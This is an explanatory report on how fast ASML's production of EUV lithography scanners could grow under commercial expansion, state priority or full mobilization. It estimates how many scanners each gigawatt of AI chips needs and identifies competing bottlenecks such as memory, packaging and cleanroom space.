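# How fast could production of EUV lithography machines, the hardest capital good in AI, be scaled under full mobilization?

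## What is the hardest capital good in AI, and what would full mobilization mean?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), almost in the X-ray range. Chipmakers use EUV machines, called scanners, for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors and memory that train and run large AI models. ASML, a Dutch company, builds every EUV scanner on the market. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for the standard model at around 65 machines in 2026.

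According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML no longer expects its planned output to meet demand in either year. A firm in that position expands as fast as it judges prudent. One or more governments with emergency powers could push for faster expansion, but how much extra output they would get is an open question. The answer matters for AI because progress may come to depend on the number of chips. The growth in the number of scanners would then be one of the limits on how quickly AI capability can rise.

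### How the machine prints a pattern

Lithography resembles photography. A chip factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The scanner projects a pattern onto the wafer from a master plate, called the mask or reticle. The light changes the photoresist it hits, the factory develops the image, and reactive gases etch the pattern into the material below. These steps make one layer of the chip. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a leading-edge chip has about 70 layers, of which about 20 need EUV (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). Machines using longer-wavelength deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print the rest.

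The scanner makes its 13.5-nanometre light from tin, because no lamp or conventional laser emits useful amounts of it. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes the sequence. A generator fires molten droplets about 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A second, much stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. The strong pulse comes from a carbon dioxide laser with an average power of roughly 20 kilowatts, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*.

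A curved mirror, shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers the light and sends it into the scanner. The tin explosions also throw off debris that would ruin this mirror, so a stream of gas sweeps it away. The mirror still gets dirty eventually, and Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that it lasts well over a year before it has to be replaced with a clean one.

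EUV light is hard to direct because nearly everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The light has to travel through a near-vacuum, and the machine has to use mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers that together reflect the light, and its surface is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, if a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be one millimetre tall.

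One group of mirrors shapes the light into a narrow slit and directs it at the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern laid on it in a material that absorbs the light. This pattern is four times larger than the one on the chip, according to the Dutch regional development body Brainport Eindhoven, and another set of mirrors shrinks the image on its way to the wafer.

The slit lights only a strip of the mask at any moment. To print the whole pattern, the mask slides through the light in one direction while the wafer slides in the other, which is why the machine is called a "scanner". One sweep covers an area of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts to the next spot, and the sweep repeats in almost 100 places per wafer. Because the pattern on the mask is larger than the printed image, the mask has to move farther and faster than the wafer. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*,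 which covers DUV machines as well as EUV ones, gives accelerations of 15 g for the mask and 5 g for the wafer, with the two motions matched to the nanometre. Meanwhile, a second table holds the next wafer while sensors measure its position, so that it is ready to be printed.

How fine a detail the machine can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

$$\text{CD} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

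CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest printable feature. The wavelength is λ, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect and focus, and k₁ covers the other process factors. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light at an NA of 1.35 and reach 38 nanometres. The standard, low-NA EUV scanner has an NA of only 0.33 but reaches 13 nanometres because its wavelength is much shorter. A newer, more expensive High-NA model, at 0.55, reaches 8 nanometres, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. High-NA machines are only now entering regular chip production. Intel began using them for some layers of a commercial processor in 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Of the 48 EUV machines that ASML counted as sold in 2025, 44 were low-NA, so EUV output still consists mostly of low-NA machines.

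### A capital good with one maker

A capital good is something that firms use to produce other goods, such as a loom or a blast furnace. It lasts for years, and firms' output is limited by how much of it they own. AI depends on a chain of capital goods. Chip factories use lithography scanners to make processors and memory, which go into the data centres where AI companies train and run their models. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, trace the chain from ASML's machines through the data centres of Google and Amazon to the models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

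The EUV scanner is arguably the hardest capital good in AI. Other equipment in the supply chain, such as gas turbines, is also scarce, but chip companies can buy EUV scanners only from ASML. The machine is also extraordinarily complicated, with 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). The finished tool weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

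An EUV machine has tighter tolerances than anything else industry builds in comparable numbers. Each layer of a chip must line up with the one beneath it to within about 3 nanometres. Errors in the moving parts add up, so most of those parts must hold their position to within less than one nanometre, as Patel points out. ASML's position sensors are accurate to about 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom.

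VerWey cites a reported price of $350 million for an EUV machine in 2023, and Patel gives a range of $300 million to $400 million. Neither separates low-NA from high-NA machines, so a low-NA machine may well cost less. Patel estimates that about $1.2 billion worth of scanners can supply the chips for a data centre that costs about $50 billion. Buyers could therefore pay several times the current price and still profit, which suggests that price is not what limits the number of machines.

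Chipmakers can print a fine layer with DUV machines instead of EUV by splitting it into several coarser exposures. This "multiple patterning" takes more masks and process steps, and it works tolerably for older generations of chip. Patel objects to relying on it for AI because larger transistors mean less computing on each chip, so a model has to spread over more chips. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second, but between neighbouring chips at about one, and between racks at roughly a tenth of that. The loss in performance is therefore greater than the drop in each chip's operations per second. Patel concedes that the industry might still turn to its older factories if computing power became valuable enough. EUV therefore has no substitute at the leading edge, but DUV is an expensive fallback for less advanced chips. The supply of DUV machines is limited too, since ASML is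 also the main producer of the best ones and plans to expand their production at the same rate as EUV.

Patel expects scanners to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029 because power, data centres and chip packaging are all simpler to expand. This is one analyst's forecast, and a shortage of memory factories or electricity could easily limit AI computing first in a given year. Even if he is wrong about the date, scanners are worth studying as long as their output is the slowest to increase when demand for every input rises.

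### Three levels of effort

People use "mobilization" for very different degrees of effort, and a growth estimate means little without knowing which one it assumes.

The lowest is a commercial boom, as in late 2026. Customers compete for machines, and the producer expands as far as it expects to profit. ASML is planning 30% more low-NA capacity for 2027 and can add it without new cleanrooms, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026). Nearly all of its expanded EUV capacity through 2027 already has a buyer. It had been studying a further 30% increase for 2028, and Evertiq reports that it now wants to exceed that.

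ASML still has shareholders, though, and in 2025, before the present expansion, it returned €8.5 billion to them and spent under €1.6 billion on property, plant and equipment, according to its *Financial performance*. This caution is reasonable in an industry with a long history of busts. If a mirror-maker triples its plant and the boom then fades, it still has to pay for the empty building. According to Patel, the caution compounds down the supply chain because each tier builds somewhat less than the tier above it needs, so the AI companies' demand is weakest by the time it reaches the suppliers furthest from them.

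State priority is the middle level. The market still operates, but a government changes its rules. It can require a supplier to fill certain orders first, a power US presidents have had for national defence since the Defense Production Act of 1950. A maker of vacuum pumps, for example, would have to supply the scanner programme before its other customers. A government can also guarantee purchases, which addresses the fear of a bust. If the state commits to buying a fixed number of mirrors each year for a decade, whatever happens to AI, the mirror-maker can safely build the larger plant. The government can also put public money into buildings, tooling or training.

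Governments already spend heavily on chips, but most of this spending does little to increase scanner output. The chips acts in the US, Europe and Asia encourage ASML's customers to build factories, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. New factories increase the demand for scanners but not the supply. State priority over the whole machine would also need an agreement among several governments, because its parts come from several countries. VerWey's list of suppliers puts the mirrors in Germany, the light source's vessel in the Netherlands, and its lasers in Germany and the United States, where a Dutch priority order has no force.

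The third level, full mobilization, is a war economy in which the state gives one product first claim on money, materials, factories and people. The state can close a competing production line to free its machinists, run plants around the clock, or pay three firms to attempt the same part in the expectation that two will fail. At ASML, it might move engineers into production from research, which cost the company €4.7 billion in 2025. It might also convert halls that now build DUV machines, of which ASML sold 279 that year. But DUV machines print most of the layers on an advanced chip, so if the state converted all of these halls, the chip factories it was trying to equip would run short of DUV machines.

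All three levels are limited by lead time, the interval between ordering something and having it ready for use. Some of that time is waiting, which priority can remove, and the rest is work. If a part spends six months in a queue and six in production, a priority order halves its lead time, but shortening it further requires changing how the part is made.

### Measuring the growth

The simplest measure of growth is the annual multiplier, m: one year's output divided by the output of the year before. ASML's plan for 2027 is a multiplier of 1.3x. If growth continues at a steady rate, output after t months is m^(t/12) times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time in months:

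$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

Modest differences in m matter a good deal after a few years, as a start from 65 machines a year shows.

| Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Yearly output after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 32 months | about 240 |
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | about 490 |
| 2x | 12 months | 2,080 |

These figures are for annual shipments. Chip production depends on the installed base, meaning all the scanners at work in chip factories, and the two grow at different rates. Each year's shipments add to a stock built up over many years, and few machines are retired. About 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold over the past 30 years are still in use. Ignoring retirements, the base's growth rate each year is that year's shipments divided by the number of machines already installed.

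Patel put the EUV base in 2026 at 250 to 300 machines. The calculation below starts with 275 at the beginning of 2026 and counts each new machine in the year it ships.

| Year | Shipments at 1.3x | Growth of base | Shipments at 2x | Growth of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 24% | 65 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 25% | 130 | 38% |
| 2028 | 110 | 26% | 260 | 55% |
| 2029 | 143 | 27% | 520 | 71% |

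With a steady multiplier, the growth rate of the installed base rises towards that of shipments, but it takes years to get there. It also falls gradually when shipments stop growing. If ASML stayed at 65 machines a year, the base would still grow by 24% in the first year, 19% in the second and 16% in the third.

A mobilization would therefore start slowly even if the factories performed very well. Doubling shipments in 2027 would enlarge the world's stock of scanners by 38% that year, compared with 25% under ASML's existing plan. Printing capacity would lag further because ASML takes each finished machine apart for transport, then rebuilds and tests it at the customer's site, which Patel says takes many months.

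## How much AI computing does one machine support, and can that be raised?

Forecasting AI growth from the number of scanners requires knowing how much computing each scanner supports. The industry usually measures AI computing by the power that the chips and their data centre draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. In March 2026 Patel calculated how many EUV scanners it takes to make a gigawatt's worth of Rubin, the AI chip Nvidia was due to release late that year.

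### From wafers to scanners

A gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nm process, 6,000 made with the older 5-nm process, and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory that feeds data to the processors. (Labels such as "3-nm" name a generation of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

A 3-nm wafer goes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total, including the 5-nm and memory wafers, at about 2 million, which implies roughly five passes per memory wafer. Each memory wafer needs far fewer passes than a processor wafer, but there are so many of them that they account for over a third of the total.

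Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and is in working order 90% of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours it then makes

$$75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760 \approx 590{,}000 \text{ passes}$$

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which he rounds to three and a half scanners per gigawatt. Those scanners can make chips for another gigawatt each year, so over ten years one scanner would support nearly three gigawatts of chips like Rubin.

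### Why only 75 wafers an hour?

ASML rates its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, and an upgrade raises this to 230 (Mujtaba, 2026, *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*). At that speed, little more than one scanner could support a gigawatt. The number of scanners needed per gigawatt changes by a factor of three depending on which speed is right.

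Scanners run below their rated speed for several reasons. The rating assumes a fixed dose of light. Photoresist needs a certain amount of energy to change, and the finest patterns often need more than the rated dose because too few photons leave ragged edges. The scanner delivers a higher dose by sweeping more slowly. Even a working scanner exposes nothing while it changes masks or waits for wafers from an earlier step. Many of the scanners in use are also older models that never reached 220 wafers per hour.

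Scanners probably average less than 220 wafers an hour, judging by a rough check against production figures. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates largely from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices that the world's factories finished about 445,000 3-nm wafers and 640,000 5-nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about nine tenths of such wafers. If each needed 20 EUV passes, which is generous for 5-nm, 275 scanners with 90% uptime would have averaged about 40 wafers an hour on this work. Memory, 2-nm chips and research make up the rest of the workload. For the overall average to reach 220, they would have to use four and a half times as much EUV as 3-nm and 5-nm production combined, which is hard to believe.

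So 75 looks reasonable as an average for the scanners now in use, and may even be high. It is a weaker guide to what a new scanner could do in a factory that kept it constantly busy, since some scanners were probably idle part of the time in 2025.

| Average wafers an hour | Passes a year | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 590,000 | 3.4 |
| 110 | 870,000 | 2.3 |
| 150 | 1.18 million | 1.7 |
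| 220 | 1.73 million | 1.2 |
| 230 | 1.81 million | 1.1 |

If the scanners are new and busy, each gigawatt probably requires around two of them, which is near the middle of this table. For the whole stock of machines, three and a half per gigawatt is a safer estimate.

### The estimate of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel then adds about 70 machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027 to the 250 to 300 already installed, with yearly output rising to 100 by 2030. That makes about 700 scanners, which could produce chips for 200 gigawatts a year at three and a half scanners per gigawatt. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, about a quarter of that annual capacity.

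The 200 gigawatts is a ceiling, because Patel's calculation assumes that AI gets every scanner, which he says will not happen. The same method gives 79 gigawatts a year for the 275 scanners of early 2026, but he expects US data centres to add only about 20 gigawatts that year. Data centres in other countries account for some of the difference, and phones, PCs and ordinary servers account for much of the rest.

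He also ignores improvements in the scanners, which makes the estimate too low. If half of the 700 scanners went to AI, they would support about 100 gigawatts a year at 75 wafers an hour, or 150 gigawatts at 110 wafers an hour.

### Faster machines

Part of the improvement is due in 2027. In July 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that 30% more machines in 2027 would bring about 45% more wafer capacity, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The average machine shipped that year would therefore be about 12% more productive than the average one shipped in 2026. This is because ASML is running out of the optics for an older, slower model and will build only newer models from 2027.

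The 45% applies only to new shipments. In 2027 the number of installed scanners grows by 25%, and their total capacity grows by about 28% because the new machines are faster.

Upgrading machines already in factories raises output faster. Many upgrades are largely software and take little machine time, so customers get the extra output at once, according to ASML (2026). But the gain from each can be small. Going from 220 to 230 wafers an hour adds 4.5%, so upgrading 100 machines adds as much output as four or five new ones. Better maintenance could raise the output of a scanner with 90% uptime by at most 11%, even if it eliminated all downtime.

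The largest planned gain comes from a stronger light source. ASML has raised the source from 600 watts to 1,000 in a demonstration, and expects this to take a scanner from 220 wafers an hour to 330, according to Zuhair's *ASML Set to Boost Chip Output 50% by 2030*. Two-thirds more light would thus give only 50% more wafers. Each wafer takes 16.4 seconds at the lower speed and would take 10.9 at the higher one. If the extra light shortens the exposure in proportion and changes nothing else, then exposure originally took about 13.6 of the 16.4 seconds. The scanner spends the remaining 2.7 or so moving between fields and swapping wafers, which brighter light does not speed up. The mask and wafer also have to move faster during exposure, or the resist gets too much light.

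How much the new source would raise a chip factory's output depends on why its scanners run at 75 wafers an hour. If the layers need a high dose, exposure takes up nearly all of the scanners' time, and the new source could raise output by almost two thirds. If the scanners spend their time waiting for wafers, it will help very little.

The new source is also years away. ASML promises 330 wafers an hour at the start of the next decade, and Mujtaba reports that its roadmap includes a model that reaches at least 300 in 2029 or 2030. Zuhair thinks heat may rule out fitting the source to older machines. The source also raises concerns about electricity, cooling and the supply of hydrogen, which keeps tin off the collecting mirror.

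Whether older scanners can be retrofitted matters more than the speed of the newest model. Suppose that 700 scanners are in use at the end of 2030 and only the 100 shipped that year have the stronger light source. If the source makes each of them 50% more productive, total capacity rises by 7%. If ASML could fit it to all 700, capacity would rise by 50%, as much as another 350 scanners would add. This is a good reason to assign engineers to retrofits early in a mobilization.

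### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

AI chips could also take up a larger share of the wafers that existing scanners print. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used only about 10% of the world's 3-nm and 5-nm wafers, so that share seemed to have a lot of room to grow.

That room is shrinking quickly at 3-nm, because the newest AI chips are moving to that process. SemiAnalysis projects that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If a government gave AI all of the 3-nm wafers in 2027, AI's supply of them would rise by only 16%.

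Before then, the main source of extra wafers for AI chips is smartphone production. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), the source of these projections, calculates that a quarter of the 3-nm wafers meant for smartphones would make about 700,000 more Rubin processors. If each draws around 3 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, together they would draw about two gigawatts.

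The 5-nm lines are a larger reserve. They produced more wafers than the 3-nm lines in 2025 and can make good AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, uses a version of the 5-nm process. But these lines also make other chips that data centres need, so AI chips could not usefully take all their capacity.

Shifting memory production to AI is harder. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. A wafer of HBM holds a third to a quarter as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM takes wafers that could have made three or four gigabytes for phones and PCs, as Patel explains.

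High prices are already forcing some of this. Patel's firm expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, and then to 500 or 600 million in 2027. But most of the lost sales are of cheap phones with little memory, so halving the number of phones frees much less than half of the memory they use.

Ordinary DRAM cannot simply replace HBM, because it is so slow that the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One HBM stack in Rubin delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge delivers at most about 0.13.

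A gentler compromise is to serve models more slowly on existing chips, which lets each chip handle more requests in total. Patel guesses that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth by serving it at half the speed. He doubts that customers want this, but under rationing they might have no choice. The gain would be larger than any improvement ASML plans for its scanners this decade.

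### Using fewer EUV passes

On the podcast where Patel set out his arithmetic, the host suggested going back to 7-nm chips, which factories can print with DUV machines and repeated exposures. He supposed that the world can make about 150,000 7-nm wafers a month, each providing half as much computing as a 3-nm wafer. At 55,000 3-nm wafers per gigawatt, a year's output would match the processors in about 16 gigawatts of Rubin. That is useful, but well short of the 50 or 100 gigawatts the host had in mind.

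Patel thinks the penalty would be far worse than half. He cites two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. When both run the same large models at the same speed for each user, Blackwell gets about 20 times as much done, although its raw arithmetic is only two or three times faster. At a 20-fold penalty, all those 7-nm wafers would be equivalent to less than two gigawatts.

But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing process, so the gap between them reflects better design, especially faster links between chips. Engineers could build some of those improvements into a new 7-nm chip. Patel accepts this but says others would not carry over. The true penalty probably lies between his figure and the host's, so old factories could supply perhaps several gigawatts of chips a year. Those chips would also need memory, and they would draw more power for the same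 work.

Memory makers could also keep more layers on DUV if EUV scanners became scarce enough, leaving the EUV machines to processor factories. At present they are moving towards EUV because one EUV exposure costs them less than several DUV ones, according to Benzinga. Even if memory used no EUV, a gigawatt of Rubin would still need about two EUV scanners at Patel's speed. The DUV machines for the memory layers would also have to come from the roughly 130 of the most capable type made each year.

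A new kind of memory, 3D DRAM, may do more in the long run. Chipmakers hope to stack DRAM cells in many layers, so that each EUV pass yields far more storage. They plan to introduce it around the end of the decade, and Patel expects it to succeed. It is a poor emergency measure because they will have to replace much of the equipment in their factories.

High-NA scanners also reduce the number of passes by printing in one exposure a pattern that would take a low-NA machine two or more. Mujtaba says a coming High-NA model will process at least 175 wafers an hour. A low-NA machine that runs at 300 would finish 150 wafers an hour if each needed two exposures, so High-NA would be about 17% faster on such layers. It would also save the processing steps between exposures, which matters for cost. On layers that need only one exposure, High-NA would be over 40% slower.

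High-NA is therefore not a quick way to make more chips of today's design. It is also new to factories. ASML (2025) reports that customers had run just over 300,000 wafers on High-NA machines by October 2025. At Patel's rate, one ordinary scanner would process that many in about six months. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that High-NA will become the cheaper option once the machines mature.

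### What runs short before scanners do

More scanners would not have produced more AI chips in 2024 or 2025. At the end of 2024 the shortage was in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers were using 98% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC then raised that capacity by about 70% in a year, and the designers' share fell to around 85%.

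Memory took its place. The same four companies used about two thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% by the last quarter of 2025. HBM's share of their spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% in two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*.

Memory is in short supply mainly because its makers have no room for more machines. They lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They started again only after prices had soared, and a new factory takes at least two years, so Patel expects little relief before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, memory makers are looking for existing floor space. Micron, an American memory maker, has bought a factory in Taiwan that used to make older chips.

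Processor factories have also run out of spare capacity. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis expected demand on TSMC's 3-nm lines to exceed their capacity in the second half of 2026, and that TSMC is sending some steps to its other factories. TSMC is also converting part of a 28-nm plant to 3-nm (Lapedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*).

Patel forecast in March 2026 that cleanrooms would be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and scanners after that. Events since then suggest that scanners may become scarce sooner. In July Fouquet told investors that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, but Evertiq reported that by October the company no longer expected to meet it. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the bank TD Cowen, estimates that TSMC will get 38 scanners in 2027 but could use about 45, Lapedus reports.

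The largest buyer's shortage of seven machines is modest, and it does not prove that scanners have replaced memory as the tightest limit. Chipmakers have to order scanners well before the buildings are ready, so ASML can be sold out while cleanrooms still limit chip output.

A mobilization that focused only on ASML would soon run short of other chipmaking equipment and cleanrooms. EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of a finished 3-nm wafer and less than 20% for memory. Most of the other equipment deposits, etches and cleans material between exposures, and each additional scanner needs a proportionate number of those machines, as well as cleanroom space. Since a chip factory takes two to three years to build, doubling the number of working scanners by the end of 2029 would require starting construction by 2027.

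## How fast is production growing now, without mobilization?

ASML expects to sell nearly 50% more EUV machines in 2026 than in 2025, after four years in which sales barely grew. The table starts in 2017, when ASML released its first EUV model designed for volume production. Before that, it sold only a handful a year, mostly for chipmakers to experiment with. The figures are unit sales from ASML's annual reports and include High-NA machines.

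| Year | EUV machines sold | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | – |
| 2018 | 18 | 1.64x |
| 2019 | 26 | 1.44x |
| 2020 | 31 | 1.19x |
| 2021 | 42 | 1.35x |
| 2022 | 40 | 0.95x |
| 2023 | 53 | 1.33x |
| 2024 | 44 | 0.83x |
| 2025 | 48 | 1.09x |
| 2026 (expected) | about 70 | about 1.45x |

The 2026 figure consists of about 65 low-NA machines, up from 44, and four or five High-NA ones. The multiplier for low-NA machines alone is 1.48x.

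The dip in 2022 is largely due to accounting. Customers were so short of machines that ASML shipped many before their final factory tests and finished the testing at the customer's site. ASML could count these machines as sold only once the customer had accepted them, so some that left the factory in 2022 were counted in 2023. ASML shipped more than 50 machines in 2022.

Unit sales of EUV machines grew at about 1.4x a year from 2017 to 2021 and then stalled. In 2025 they were only 14% higher than in 2021. ASML's EUV revenue rose by 39% in 2025, to €11.6 billion, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of its investor call, but the number of machines sold rose by just 9%. Newer models cost more because they print more wafers, and High-NA machines cost more still.

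### The plans for 2027 and 2028

ASML raised its plans several times during 2026. In April it expected to deliver at least 60 low-NA machines that year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July it expected about 65. The 30% increase planned for 2027 would bring output to about 85, and the further 30% under study for 2028 would bring it to 110. Low-NA output would then have grown to two and a half times its 2025 level in three years, an average of 1.36x a year, or a doubling time of 27 months.

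In July, ASML set these numbers to match customer demand, not necessarily the most it could build. When an analyst on the investor call asked whether 85 machines was the ceiling for 2027, finance chief Dassen said it was the balance ASML then saw between demand and supply, and that the company would look for more if customers needed it (*艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). He also said ASML was preparing for 110 machines in 2028, though it did not yet have orders for that many, because customers' forecasts were so strong.

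By October those forecasts had exceeded the plans for both years. Fouquet, the chief executive, said on 14 October that ASML was looking for ways to expand further, "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). He gave no new figure. A month earlier, JPMorgan analysts had met Dassen and got the impression that ASML was considering more than 110 machines for 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

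Fouquet's emphasis on 2028 suggests that ASML can no longer add much to its 2027 production. Customers wait more than a year for an EUV machine, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The machine spends less than half of that time in ASML's clean rooms, so much of the preparation for machines due in late 2027 has to begin in 2026.

The boom already gives ASML some of the protection that guaranteed government purchases would. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* points out that customers have started making down payments with their orders, which makes it safer for ASML to expand. Some want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML will also raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*. ASML is therefore planning to grow 1.3x a year with prices rising, customers' money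 in hand and orders two years ahead.

### Where the extra machines come from

ASML's existing buildings have room for both 30% increases. The company assembles its machines in cabins, which are separate compartments of the clean room. Some cabins hold prototypes and research machines, which ASML is moving elsewhere so that it can use every cabin to build machines for sale.

ASML is also reducing the time each machine spends in a cabin. TNW reports that assembly and testing took about 22 weeks a few quarters before July 2026, and that ASML is aiming for 15 or 16. Part of the saving comes from doing fewer tests. Dassen believes ASML can do this without lowering quality, and says customers are open to it.

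A simple formula gives the effect on output:

$$\text{machines in progress} = \text{machines per year} \times \frac{\text{weeks per machine}}{52}$$

ASML builds 65 machines a year, and each takes 22 weeks, so about 27 or 28 are in progress at any time, each in its own cabin. If every machine took 15.5 weeks, the same cabins could produce 92 a year, 42% more, which would cover the whole increase planned for 2027. Building 110 a year at that speed would require about 33 cabins, and ASML might get the extra five by moving research machines out.

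The calculation is rough. ASML may have made part of the cut before mid-2026, High-NA machines need space too, and a cabin can work at this speed only if parts arrive on time. But it explains how output could rise by almost 70% without a new building. It also suggests that ASML cannot make many more cuts like this. Producing 220 machines a year in 33 cabins would require building and testing each machine in under eight weeks.

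Shorter testing also risks shipping a machine with a fault that a factory test would have caught. Engineers then have to find the fault at the customer's site, where it delays chip production.

According to Dassen, ASML and its suppliers invested heavily in the parts that take longest to make, and can now get more out of that investment. At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand. According to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026), the company responded with a large expansion that it could activate when needed, and was activating it at full pace by April 2026.

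Part of today's growth therefore comes from spare capacity that ASML and its suppliers built years ago, so 1.3x is a poor guide to how fast they can add capacity from scratch. Once they have used up the spare capacity, even maintaining that rate will require new plant ordered well in advance.

For now, ASML's pace of production is increasing quickly. Dassen said in July that the company raises it every quarter and ends each year faster than it began. The sales figures are consistent with this. Excluding services and upgrades, sales were €6.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to ASML. Its fourth-quarter forecast, in *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), implies about €11 billion, or 34% of the year's total.

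If EUV shipments follow the same pattern, ASML will end 2026 building low-NA machines at a rate of nearly 90 a year. The true rate is probably lower, because sales of DUV machines were unusually weak early in the year and the EUV models sold in the second half are more expensive on average. Even so, 85 machines in 2027 looks well within reach. ASML has to introduce a faster model while it expands, but it plans to ship only small numbers of it in 2027.

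### The new campus

On 8 September 2026 ASML began building Brainport Industries Campus North, its second large site in Eindhoven. The campus could eventually have room for up to 20,000 workers, compared with the more than 44,500 people ASML now employs worldwide (Hsiao 2026, *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*). Many of them may work in offices, so machine production would not necessarily grow in proportion.

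Dassen told investors in July that the campus was for the period beyond 2028, so it will not help produce the 85 machines planned for 2027 or the 110 under study for 2028. ASML thus expects to wait more than two years after breaking ground for any extra output from the campus, even though it could sell everything it made there. Emergency powers could shorten the work, for instance through faster permits and round-the-clock construction. But a mobilization that started in 2027 would still have to rely on existing buildings for its first year or two, either ASML's own or clean rooms taken over from other firms.

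### The target of 90 machines by 2025

In late 2022 ASML told investors that it wanted to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. ASML's own announcement gave the date as 2025 or 2026. ASML sold 48 machines in 2025 and expects to sell about 70 in 2026, well short of 90 in either year. SemiAnalysis had doubted both that ASML could ship that many and that customers would want them.

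The target was for capacity, though, and a company that can make 90 machines will still sell only 48 if customers order only 48.

Weak demand accounts for much of the shortfall. ASML had been unable to keep up with orders during the Covid boom, but the boom was already fading when it set the target. SemiAnalysis estimated in the same article that chip factories were running far below capacity and that this would get worse in early 2023. Memory makers lost money that year, and some cut their investment sharply. ASML could probably have built more than the 44 EUV machines it sold in 2024, since it had shipped more than 50 in 2022.

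When orders came back, ASML raised output by about 22 machines in one year, making up about half of the 42-machine gap between 2025 sales and the target.

The other 20 machines are harder to explain. ASML seems to have had most of the floor space. If it can make 110 machines a year in its buildings at 15.5 weeks each, it could have made about 78 at the old speed of 22 weeks. But it probably lacked the trained staff and parts for 90, since it needs until 2027 or 2028 to reach that number even during a boom. Some customers also had no clean-room space for more machines in 2026, so demand that year may also have been below 90.

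Weak demand therefore explains at least half of the miss, and probably more. It also helps explain the missing capacity, because ASML had little reason to hire people and buy parts for machines nobody had ordered.

### Patel's ceiling for 2030

In March 2026 Patel expected ASML to make at most slightly more than 100 machines a year by 2030. Four months later ASML was studying an increase to 110 in 2028. Patel's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 were within a few machines of ASML's current plans, but he expected slower growth after that. Going from his 80 machines in 2027 to 100 in 2030 requires growth of only 8% a year, while ASML is considering 30% for 2028 alone.

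Patel may still be right. ASML has not yet built 110 machines in a year, and its suppliers could keep it from doing so.

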